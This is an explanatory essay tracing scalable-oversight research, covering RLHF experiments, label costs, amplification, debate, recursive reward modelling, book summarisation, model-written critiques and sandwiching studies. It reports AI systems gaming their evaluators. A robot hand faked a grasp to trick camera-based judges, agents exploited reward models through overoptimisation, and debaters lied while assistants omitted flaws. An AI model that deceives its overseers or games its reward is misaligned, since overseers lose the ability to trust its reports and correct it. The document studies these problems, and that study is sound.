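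The researchers usually trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the choices, and averaged their normalised predictions. To choose which pairs to show the person, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and write that the program would ideally estimate how valuable each answer would be, as Krueger and colleagues had tried to do for single rewards.

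### What came from the 2016 list

Some earlier systems learned only during episodes in which a human trainer gave feedback. Amodei and colleagues wanted to beat this baseline, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive for even their simplest tasks. The reward model Christiano and colleagues used is an example of supervised reward learning, and asking humans about the pairs on which the three models disagree is active reward learning.

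The algorithm for the Atari games also learns how good each situation is in the long run from predicted rewards on footage nobody watched, which is close to unsupervised value iteration. The agents did not learn a model of how the world responds to their actions, and the experiment did not use distant supervision or a hierarchy of agents.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a reward model separately from the policy naturally produces a form of semi-supervised learning. They also observe that the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has become less common. Methods with other names still use the idea.

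But the experiment differed from the 2016 plan in two ways. Amodei and colleagues had suggested giving estimated rewards less weight than observed ones, whereas the 2017 agents had no observed rewards. Their reward was the average of the three models' predictions, however much the models disagreed.

The label also changed. In the 2016 framework, a person could spend hours inspecting before giving one of the rare labels. In 2017, contractors made each choice in three to five seconds and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. The experiment therefore saved human time both by asking for few labels and by making each one quick. Asking for fewer labels doesn't make any of them less accurate, but a quick look can miss something a long inspection would catch.

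### How far 900 choices go

The backflip has no official score, so the researchers could judge it only by watching. One of the researchers chose between the clips, and knew exactly what to look for. OpenAI's team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. That function produced a backflip too, but OpenAI describes it as a lot less elegant than the one learned from human choices.

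Two other new behaviours needed similar amounts of feedback. A cheetah-like robot learned from 800 choices, in under an hour, to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking, an agent learned from about 1,300 choices to drive level with the other cars. It did so much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this.

To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used standard tasks with a known reward and hid that reward from the agent. They compared agents trained on human choices, on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle so that the agents couldn't take the shortcut Amodei and colleagues had proposed as an experiment. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because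 the agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling was bad.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human choices did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The program's choices were at most about twice as efficient as human choices, and on some tasks no better. With 1,400 choices from the program, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices clearly beat the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. Each human result comes from a single run, so a gap on one task could be partly luck.

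The usual rewards for these robotics tasks include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Torques don't show up on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was sensible in a test of how many labels an agent needs, but it also removed a part of the objective that the evaluators couldn't judge. A real robot might strain its motors and still look fine in a 1.5-second clip.

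The seven Atari games were harder, and the agents got 5,500 human choices in each. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 of the program's choices matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close to that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Human choices often did about as well as 40% fewer choices from the program, which would make 5,500 human choices equivalent to about 3,300 of the program's. The researchers attributed this to mistakes, differences between contractors and bursts of labelling that put too many labels on one stage of the agent's learning.

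The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system did not work at all on Qbert or Breakout. In the ordinary version of Enduro, the agent learned better from human feedback than from the true score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes a car, so it gets almost no reward from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

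In the Atari runs, each clip covered 25 steps, so across 5,500 pairs of clips people saw 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. This fits the claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1%.

### Which parts did the work

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, using the program's choices so that human error wouldn't affect the comparison. Picking questions by disagreement didn't reliably help, and on some tasks the agents did worse with it than with randomly chosen pairs. This may be because three models can disagree about behaviour that, like the rewards in Krueger's corridor, doesn't affect what the agent should do next. Most of the reduction in human feedback came from the reward model.

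Collecting feedback throughout training mattered much more. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that without fresh feedback, a reward model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations. As in the experiment with the cacti, the labels were correct but covered too little, in this case only behaviour the agent no longer showed.

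The length of the clips affected how much the reward model learned from an hour of human time. Agents that learned from single frames would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved people hardly any time, since they still had to work out what was going on. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier work in which people compared whole attempts at a task, but less than ten times as much human time.

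The researchers had chosen comparisons over scores because people gave more consistent answers when comparing. Comparisons also trained the robots much better than scores did, even when a program supplied perfect scores, because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither format was consistently better.

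By the end, labels cost about as much as computing. A day of training on one Atari game cost roughly $25 in rented computer time, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further cuts in feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. At those prices, a label cost as much as 14,400 steps of training, or 16 minutes of play. In his earlier essay, Christiano had put the cost of a label at that of a thousand whole episodes.

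That saving depends on each label taking only a few seconds. If each of the 5,000 labels had required the office manager's three-hour inspection, they would have cost about $109,000 at the same wage. The experiment showed that an agent can learn a complicated behaviour from a small number of quick judgements. It didn't test a goal that takes hours to judge, the case Amodei and colleagues had started from.

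### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In another of the team's tasks, a robot had to grasp an object while evaluators judged it on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object when it wasn't. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents adopting policies that trick their evaluators, and says the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

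This failure came from errors in the human choices, not from a shortage of labels. A hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so people mistook one for the other. The reward model learned what people preferred, and the agent did what the reward model scored highly. A thousand more choices from the same camera angle would have taught the robot to fake the grasp more reliably.

None of the method's safeguards would have helped much. The 10% correction is for slips that are as likely to favour one clip as the other, but these mistakes all favoured the fake grasp. Three reward models trained on the same mistaken choices would tend to agree, so the program would have been unlikely to send those clips for comparison again. Continued feedback wouldn't have fixed the problem either. Leike and colleagues say that regular feedback lets a person spot and correct undesired behaviour,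 but this works only if the person can see the behaviour.

Unlike the office robot with its mess under the rug, the hand was never given an occasional long inspection, because its reward came only from the clips. Looking from the side now and then would have shown whether it held the object, and the researchers could have used the camera view as a proxy and checked it against the side view.

In that sense, the failure is still a problem of scarce feedback, because a correct evaluation was available but the evaluators didn't have it. The evaluators themselves, though, were in the position of an overseer who can't evaluate the system's work. The 2017 method addressed scarce feedback by asking for a small number of quick labels, but the problem of judging the system's work appeared as soon as a quick look wasn't enough to tell success from behavior that only looked successful.

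To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This made each label more accurate rather than increasing the number of labels. But OpenAI claims only to have dealt with this particular problem. The lines show where the hand is, but they would not show whether its grip was too weak to lift the object or strong enough to crush something fragile. The fix also depended on someone noticing the trick and knowing what a real grasp looks like. If nobody knew how to check the work, the designers would not know what visual cues to add.

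### From robots to language models

OpenAI applied the method to language models two years later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI had released that year, on human choices between passages of text. People chose the best of four options at a time, so each reading of the opening passage produced more information.

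A language model can find odd text that a reward model overrates, much as the Pong agents found endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues limited this by changing the reward to

*R* = *r* − β log(π / ρ),

where *r* is the reward model's score for a passage, π is the probability that the model in training gives to it, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model becomes ten times as likely as the old one to write a passage, the penalty is 2.3β. This keeps the text close to the kind on which people had trained the reward model.

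With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Summarising articles and online posts took 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

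Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers' habits were partly responsible. The instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Unlike the evaluators of the robot hand, they had the whole article on the screen and could have read it. Their shortcut saved time but biased many labels towards copied text. A shortage of time can therefore produce systematic errors as well as too few labels.

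A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, spent more effort on each label. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelling. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

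The team also tested what happened as they trained a model harder to score well on an earlier version of the reward model. Summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Even a reward model trained on good labels has errors, and strong optimisation produces summaries that score well because of them.

Stiennon and colleagues chose a task where mistakes are easy to notice, since anyone can check a summary by reading the original post. For future work, they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output, and they suggested training AI systems to help people judge it. By 2020, researchers working on human feedback were describing the problem of judging superhuman systems as the next step, though much of their own effort had gone into the cost and quality of ordinary labels.

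Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method for InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to the work on simulated robots and Atari games. They call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a name that Kaufmann and colleagues date to 2021 and 2022. Christiano and his co-authors had called it preference-based reinforcement learning.

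### What a human label costs now

Human labels have become much more expensive since the Atari experiments, where a choice cost about 0.7 cents. Lambert puts a single human preference at $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10, while a leading AI model can supply one for less than a cent. The increase must be partly because comparing two long answers about medicine or programming takes more time and knowledge than deciding which clip shows a better jump. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* gave a rule of thumb of 100,000 human preferences for an RLHF run, though the rule was already going out of date when the article appeared. At $1 to $10 each, that many preferences would cost between $100,000 and $1 million.

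Companies still pay such sums. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Its data arrived in weekly batches over six weeks so that people could judge the newest version of the model, for the same reason that the Pong agents needed fresh labels. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that developers of the most advanced language models now spend more on human data than on computing. They cite the labelling company Scale AI, which expected its sales to more than double to $2 billion in 2025. That figure covers every kind of data the company sells, so we can't tell from it how much customers spend on choices between two answers.

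Human choices have also become a smaller part of the training method. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a single sequence in 2022 and 2023: example answers, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems had become central, and in 2026 some developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. AI systems now write most of the example answers, but people still write prompts, set hard tasks and establish the correct answers for tests. According to Lambert, the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown because the leading companies don't publish it.

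Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. If so, replacing people with AI judges makes labels plentiful but risks more systematic error. The rule assumes that people can see what they are judging, but the evaluators of the robot hand could not.

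## Helping the judge: the proposals of 2018 and the book summaries of 2021

The person who chose between clips of a robot could recognise a backflip without being able to do one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) place such tasks in the middle of a scale of difficulty. The easiest tasks are ones people can demonstrate, such as labelling an image. In the hardest, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help, so someone has to point it out. That criticism may also be wrong, in which case someone has to point out the error in it.

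A person who cannot judge a system's work alone needs help, whereas the office manager in the 2016 example needed more time. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to provide that help: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. Each uses AI systems to help a person judge AI systems, an idea Christiano had mentioned in his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

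### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a task nor take in enough information to judge how well a machine does it. A person might be able to judge it in the very long run, for example by watching economic growth for several years, but feedback that slow is hard to learn from. Some of these tasks can therefore be judged correctly, but only too late, which is close to the scarce-feedback sense of scalable oversight. The paper does not use the term, though, and cites the 2016 list only for the dangers of optimising a proxy.

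Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. An AI system could learn to imitate human opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be poor. It could also learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new result takes ten years. In iterated amplification, a person, H, breaks the question into parts, such as which design would serve more people, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each, and puts them to copies of an AI system, X. H then combines the answers, which requires value judgements, such as how much a shorter wait is worth. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for H and the copies of X working together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines this step simply as a person answering a question with access to a model.

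Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and a program records every subquestion and final answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, which means choosing subquestions and combining the answers.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. X learns to give the same final answers by itself, without asking subquestions.

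X starts by answering at random, so it can't help H, who can answer only the easy questions alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones and delegate them to X, and X then learns to answer the harder ones too. H and X together should always do a little better than X alone, which gives X something to learn from. The delegation can be very inefficient as long as it helps at all. If everything goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H.

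The researchers tested the method on five computing problems, with a short program in place of H. In one, X gets a list that sends each of 64 positions to another position, and has to find where a chain of up to 63 jumps ends. To follow 40 jumps, the program uses X to find where 20 jumps lead, then where another 20 lead from there. The program can also look up any single jump, and the result is always correct. In another problem, X has to find the shortest route between two points in a 64-point network.

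X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while amplification called the program that stood in for the expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem. If a person had been the expert, amplification would have saved them a huge amount of time.

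The method was meant for tasks nobody can judge, but the experiments used tasks with known answers, and the benefit they measured was that it needed less expert help. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can break up messy real tasks. They point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals, as a reason to expect that people can.

### Debate

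Irving and colleagues start from almost the same problem, tasks "too complicated for a human to directly judge", and do not use the 2016 term either. In their proposal, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

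In their example, a person asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which appeals to the person because it is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, which the person had not thought of. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the person's mind. The person never has to list every advantage of every destination, because the two systems pick out the point that decides the matter.

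The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both systems is to be honest.

A debate can also be very short compared with everything that bears on the question. If each statement has five possible replies, there are about 9.8 million possible debates of ten statements, and the judge hears only one. If both sides chose their best statements, the result is evidence about all the others, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is the better player by watching one game between them.

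Irving and colleagues show how this can work for counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, whereas a judge working alone would have to check a million numbers.

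Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources they need. In its terms, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching perfect debaters. This class includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A judge who only checks proposed answers can settle problems in NP, which most experts believe is much smaller. The result assumes that the judge makes no errors and the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the researchers offer it only as an analogy.

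People could count the primes up to a million, but it would be tedious, so debate would save time there too. Still, Irving and colleagues treat the time people spend judging as a separate problem from getting correct verdicts, which debate is supposed to ensure. To save that time, they propose using a reward model, as in the backflip experiment, to judge most of the debates.

They tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they took turns revealing. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. In the version closest to the proposal, the liar had to name its digit in advance, and the honest debater won a picture only if it could beat all nine possible lies. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the two orders of play.

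| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing to one answer makes lying much harder, because the liar can no longer adapt to what the honest debater reveals. The experiment also made honesty easier to defend than it may be elsewhere, because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and the judge needed no expertise to understand a pixel. In 2018 no debater could reason better than people in ordinary language, so the researchers instead gave theirs more information than the judge, who could have read the digit if shown the whole picture.

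They also worry that human judges may reject a true argument that contradicts their beliefs, or may be unable to follow one that relies on unfamiliar concepts. If a debate about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to one step, the judge might have to check that step without knowing what many of its terms mean. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a further problem, which Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short rebuttal. Some later experimenters changed the rules. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for instance, the judge could talk to the debaters between turns.

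### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to extend the method behind the backflip to tasks "too complex for humans to evaluate directly". They listed several reasons why a person might be unable to judge an outcome. It might be very technical, like raw machine code, or too big, like a company's whole computer network. Its effects might take a long time to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

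Recursive reward modelling uses a chain of agents. A person trains the first agent, A₁, by giving feedback to a reward model on a task simple enough for the person to judge alone. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which learns a harder task. It might provide a summary, a relevant fact or an answer to part of the problem. A₂ then helps the person judge A₃, and so on. The person still gives the feedback at every stage, but relies on the agents for more and more of the detail.

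Someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read an entire novel to judge each attempt. Other agents could help by summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how characters develop and assessing how well the prose flows. People can train these assistants because each covers one aspect of the book and produces far less text than a novel.

Leike and colleagues warn that the assistants have to cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is original, the author agent can neglect originality, or copy another book, without getting a lower reward. One agent could propose a list of things to check, and another could look for gaps in it.

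The method assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it, as with reviewing a scientific paper. Leike and colleagues class it as a form of iterated amplification, but X learned to imitate the answers of a person with helpers, whereas here the person with helpers only judges the results. The agent can therefore find solutions that neither the person nor the helpers would have thought of.

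The novel is an example of scarce time. Many readers can tell whether a fantasy novel is good, but none could read thousands of drafts. Most people, however, could study the machine code for a year without learning whether it works. Leike and colleagues list both kinds of difficulty and offer one method for them. They mention the 2016 problem by name, but describe it as training an agent with sparse human feedback and call it narrower than their own. At the end of 2018, they still used "scalable oversight" in its original sense.

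### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, OpenAI tried this kind of delegation with people on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so neither they nor the people training them could work on a whole book at once.

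A simple program first cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, leaving about 20 summaries. The model summarised those in groups of up to eight, then wrote a single summary of the remaining summaries. At each level, its input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, as context for the story so far.

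People trained the model separately on tasks at each level. They wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. The researchers began with passages from the openings of books. Once the model summarized these well enough, they moved to the next level up, and later to tasks from anywhere in the book.

At the higher levels, the labellers compared summaries of lower-level summaries. They had not read the book, and their instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. If a lower-level summary named the wrong character as the murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate.

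Using smaller tasks saved a lot of human time. A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. In the time labellers spent on 100,000 example summaries and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. Comparisons saved even more time, taking about 1.8 minutes each for passages of the original text, while reading a passage and writing an example summary took 6.5 minutes.

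Wu and colleagues did need people to read books to evaluate the finished summaries. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, which took at least 960 hours in total. Each labeller wrote a summary, then rated the other labeller's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

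Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A detail in a mystery novel may seem too trivial to include in a summary until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through a hundred small moments, none important enough to include in the summary of its own passage.

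The most common complaint from labellers who had read the books was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also missed the point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. The summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy, presumably because the model had learned about them in its earlier training. A labeller who knew only the lower-level summaries would have had trouble noticing these errors.

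These errors built up, and summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Training at the higher levels also helped less than the researchers had hoped. A model trained only on the opening section of each book and the first summary of summaries did about as well as one trained at every level, and the last and most heavily trained model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this. The labels may have got worse, since labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were less coherent.

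### One method for two shortages

Wu and colleagues introduce their 2021 work as progress on scalable oversight, and credit the term to the 2016 list. But they use it for both problems, applying it to tasks that are hard to evaluate either because they take a lot of time or because they need specialised knowledge. Jan Leike was a co-author, as he had been in 2018, when the term meant only sparse feedback.

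The book study addresses the time that judging takes. Any of the labellers could read a novel and judge whether a summary was fair, as they did for the 40 test books. Delegation reduced a 13-hour job to a series of short ones, with some loss of accuracy. It served as a proxy for reading the whole book, and the researchers could check it against judgments from labellers who had done so.

The researchers also offered the method as a model for judgements people can't make alone. Their example was a summary of an entire field of science, which a person would need a huge amount of time and expertise to assess. Splitting that task would save time, but it would reduce the expertise needed only if the pieces required less of it than the whole. A paragraph from the middle of a physics paper may be as baffling to an outsider as the full paper. The experiment did not test this, because each page of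 a novel is easy to read.

The 2016 plan already included delegation, in the form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trace the idea of splitting tasks partly to the same tradition, citing 1993 work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. In the 2016 hierarchy, however, the top-level agent rewards the sub-agents without human input. In the book study, the reward at every level comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons at all levels, and model-written summaries from lower levels help people judge the higher ones. A bad summary of the whole book does not lower the reward for the earlier summaries that caused the problem.

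In both schemes, the person at the top can miss a mistake, such as a discarded phone or a dance reported as a proposal. The book study makes such mistakes easier to trace, because anyone can follow a doubtful sentence down through the summaries to the original page. Leike and colleagues had suggested combining the two ideas, with a reward model at each level of the hierarchy. For the fantasy novel, people would give feedback on spelling and tone at the low level and on plot and character at the high level.

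### Model-written criticism

An assistant can help a judge by pointing out flaws in an answer, as well as by summarising the material. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to answer questions about a short text, such as "Summarize the story's setting", and to criticise such answers. For instance, one criticism of an answer about a medieval kingdom was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

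Labellers then looked for flaws in answers written by the model, by people doing their best, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in a plausible answer. Half the time the labellers worked alone. The other half, they saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They had no time limit.

With this help they found about 50% more flaws. When an answer had a hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own answers, up from 54%, and their average rating of those answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

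To check whether the labellers had simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading answers to judge the criticisms. These writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when the labellers had help and 73% when the labellers did not, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. Most were fairly minor complaints about something missing, but the labellers also found more serious errors.

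Labellers took slightly longer with the assistance because they had more to write, but each label was more accurate, as it was when OpenAI added white lines to the robot's video. Saunders and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for scalable oversight, which they define as giving feedback on tasks that are hard for humans to evaluate, but they say their own task was not hard. It took people ten minutes at most, and the model had learned to criticise from the same group of labellers, so it was unlikely to write anything that none of them would have thought of. It mostly made them more careful, which is weak evidence about systems people cannot judge. Reviewers who have never heard of a certain type of security hole, for example, need an assistant that can tell them about it.

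Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

They also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They had the model write two answers and pick the better one by predicting whether each contained a flaw. They compared this with picking the answer whose criticism people found less serious. For summaries, the model's own predictions led to better choices, so it seemed to have information that its written criticisms left out. The gap did not shrink in larger models. Some of that information may have been useless to a judge, such as the recognisable writing style of a careless labeller. But if a model detects a real flaw and cannot explain it, the person it is helping will still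 miss it.

### Is the argument circular?

People need an assistant because they cannot judge an AI system's work. The assistant is an AI system too, which raises the question of who judges it. In the experiment with criticisms, the same model wrote the answers and criticised them. If people must solve the problem of judging AI systems before they can trust the assistant, they can't use it to solve that problem.

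Leike and colleagues reply with an argument that resembles a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a statement for the number 1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. A person can judge A₁ without help because its task is simple. If A₁ is reliable, the person and A₁ together can judge A₂, and if A₂ is reliable, they can go on to A₃. The person never has to trust an assistant that nobody could check. The argument would be circular if the assistant's task were as hard to judge as the system's, but the chain starts with an easier task.

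That reply works only if errors do not build up along the chain, which Leike and colleagues call an important open question. Suppose the lowest assistant is right 99% of the time, and every answer above it depends on two answers from the level below. If nobody corrects mistakes, the answers five levels up are right only about 72% of the time. If someone corrects half of the wrong answers at each level, the error rate stays at about 1% however long the chain is. The final accuracy therefore depends much more on how well people catch mistakes than on how good the first assistant is.

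In the book study, labellers caught too few mistakes. They judged each summary against the summaries below it, so they could not correct a mistake already in those. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when something looked confusing or contradictory, and thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors. They decided against it because their models could read so little text at once and because it would have complicated the work.

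Each assistant's task also has to be easier to judge than the one it helps with, and sometimes it isn't. Saunders and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to solve climate change. The answer depends on difficult economic questions, whose answers depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so in this case the assistants would lead the person in a circle.

Other tasks are more favourable, since checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. If an assistant says that a web address lets anybody download the customer list, a reviewer who has never heard of that type of security hole can try the address instead of trusting the assistant. But this protects only against false alarms. If the assistant misses the hole, or finds it and doesn't report it, the reviewer has nothing to check and approves the code as before.

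Debate partly addresses the problem of an assistant leaving things out. Bob can win by mentioning what Alice omitted, so the judge can rely on their rivalry without trusting either of them. The two systems have to be about equally capable, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model to make them equal, but both copies may then be ignorant of the same things. Debate also relies more on the person even though it requires less trust in the assistants, because the judge still has to recognise the better argument.

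The circularity objection therefore does not defeat these methods in general, but it shows what each one has to get right. In the book study, researchers could measure how inaccurate the chain of summaries had become because they could pay people to read 40 books. When nobody can make the full judgement, researchers have to look for a substitute, such as a task where experts know the answer and the judge does not.

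## Judges who know less than the system: from exam questions in 2022 to weak AI supervisors

In November 2022, a team led by Samuel Bowman at Anthropic defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They cite the 2016 list for the term, but their definition does not depend on what a label costs. The problem they define is hard to study. No system in 2022 outperformed people so broadly, so researchers could not test their methods on such systems. Even with such a system, it would be hard to tell whether a method had worked, because someone would have to know the right answers.

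### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra had proposed a way round this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Her example was medical advice. A large language model has memorised more medical research than any one doctor, but also outdated studies and uninformed posts from social media. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors then check the result.

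The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system. The doctors provide an answer independent of the overseers. The company with the unrecognised security hole had no such answer.

Anthropic's version of the design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable work from the model until they are convinced they have succeeded, and then the experts check whether they have. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. Eventually they judge whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no one could run the outer loop for a system that outperforms the experts.

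The non-experts in this design fall short because they lack skills or knowledge, not because their time is limited. A full sandwiching experiment would therefore test scalable oversight in the sense that concerns superhuman systems. The first such experiment did so on only one of its two tasks.

### Exam questions and five-minute stories

Anthropic simplified the design. Participants could chat with the model, an assistant with 52 billion parameters, but could not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone.

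One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams for school, university and professional students. Participants had no time limit but could not search the web. The other task used QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The assistant had the full text. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. They learned from their instructions that the limit was intentional and would usually be too short to read the whole story.

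| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with assistant | 75% | 77% |
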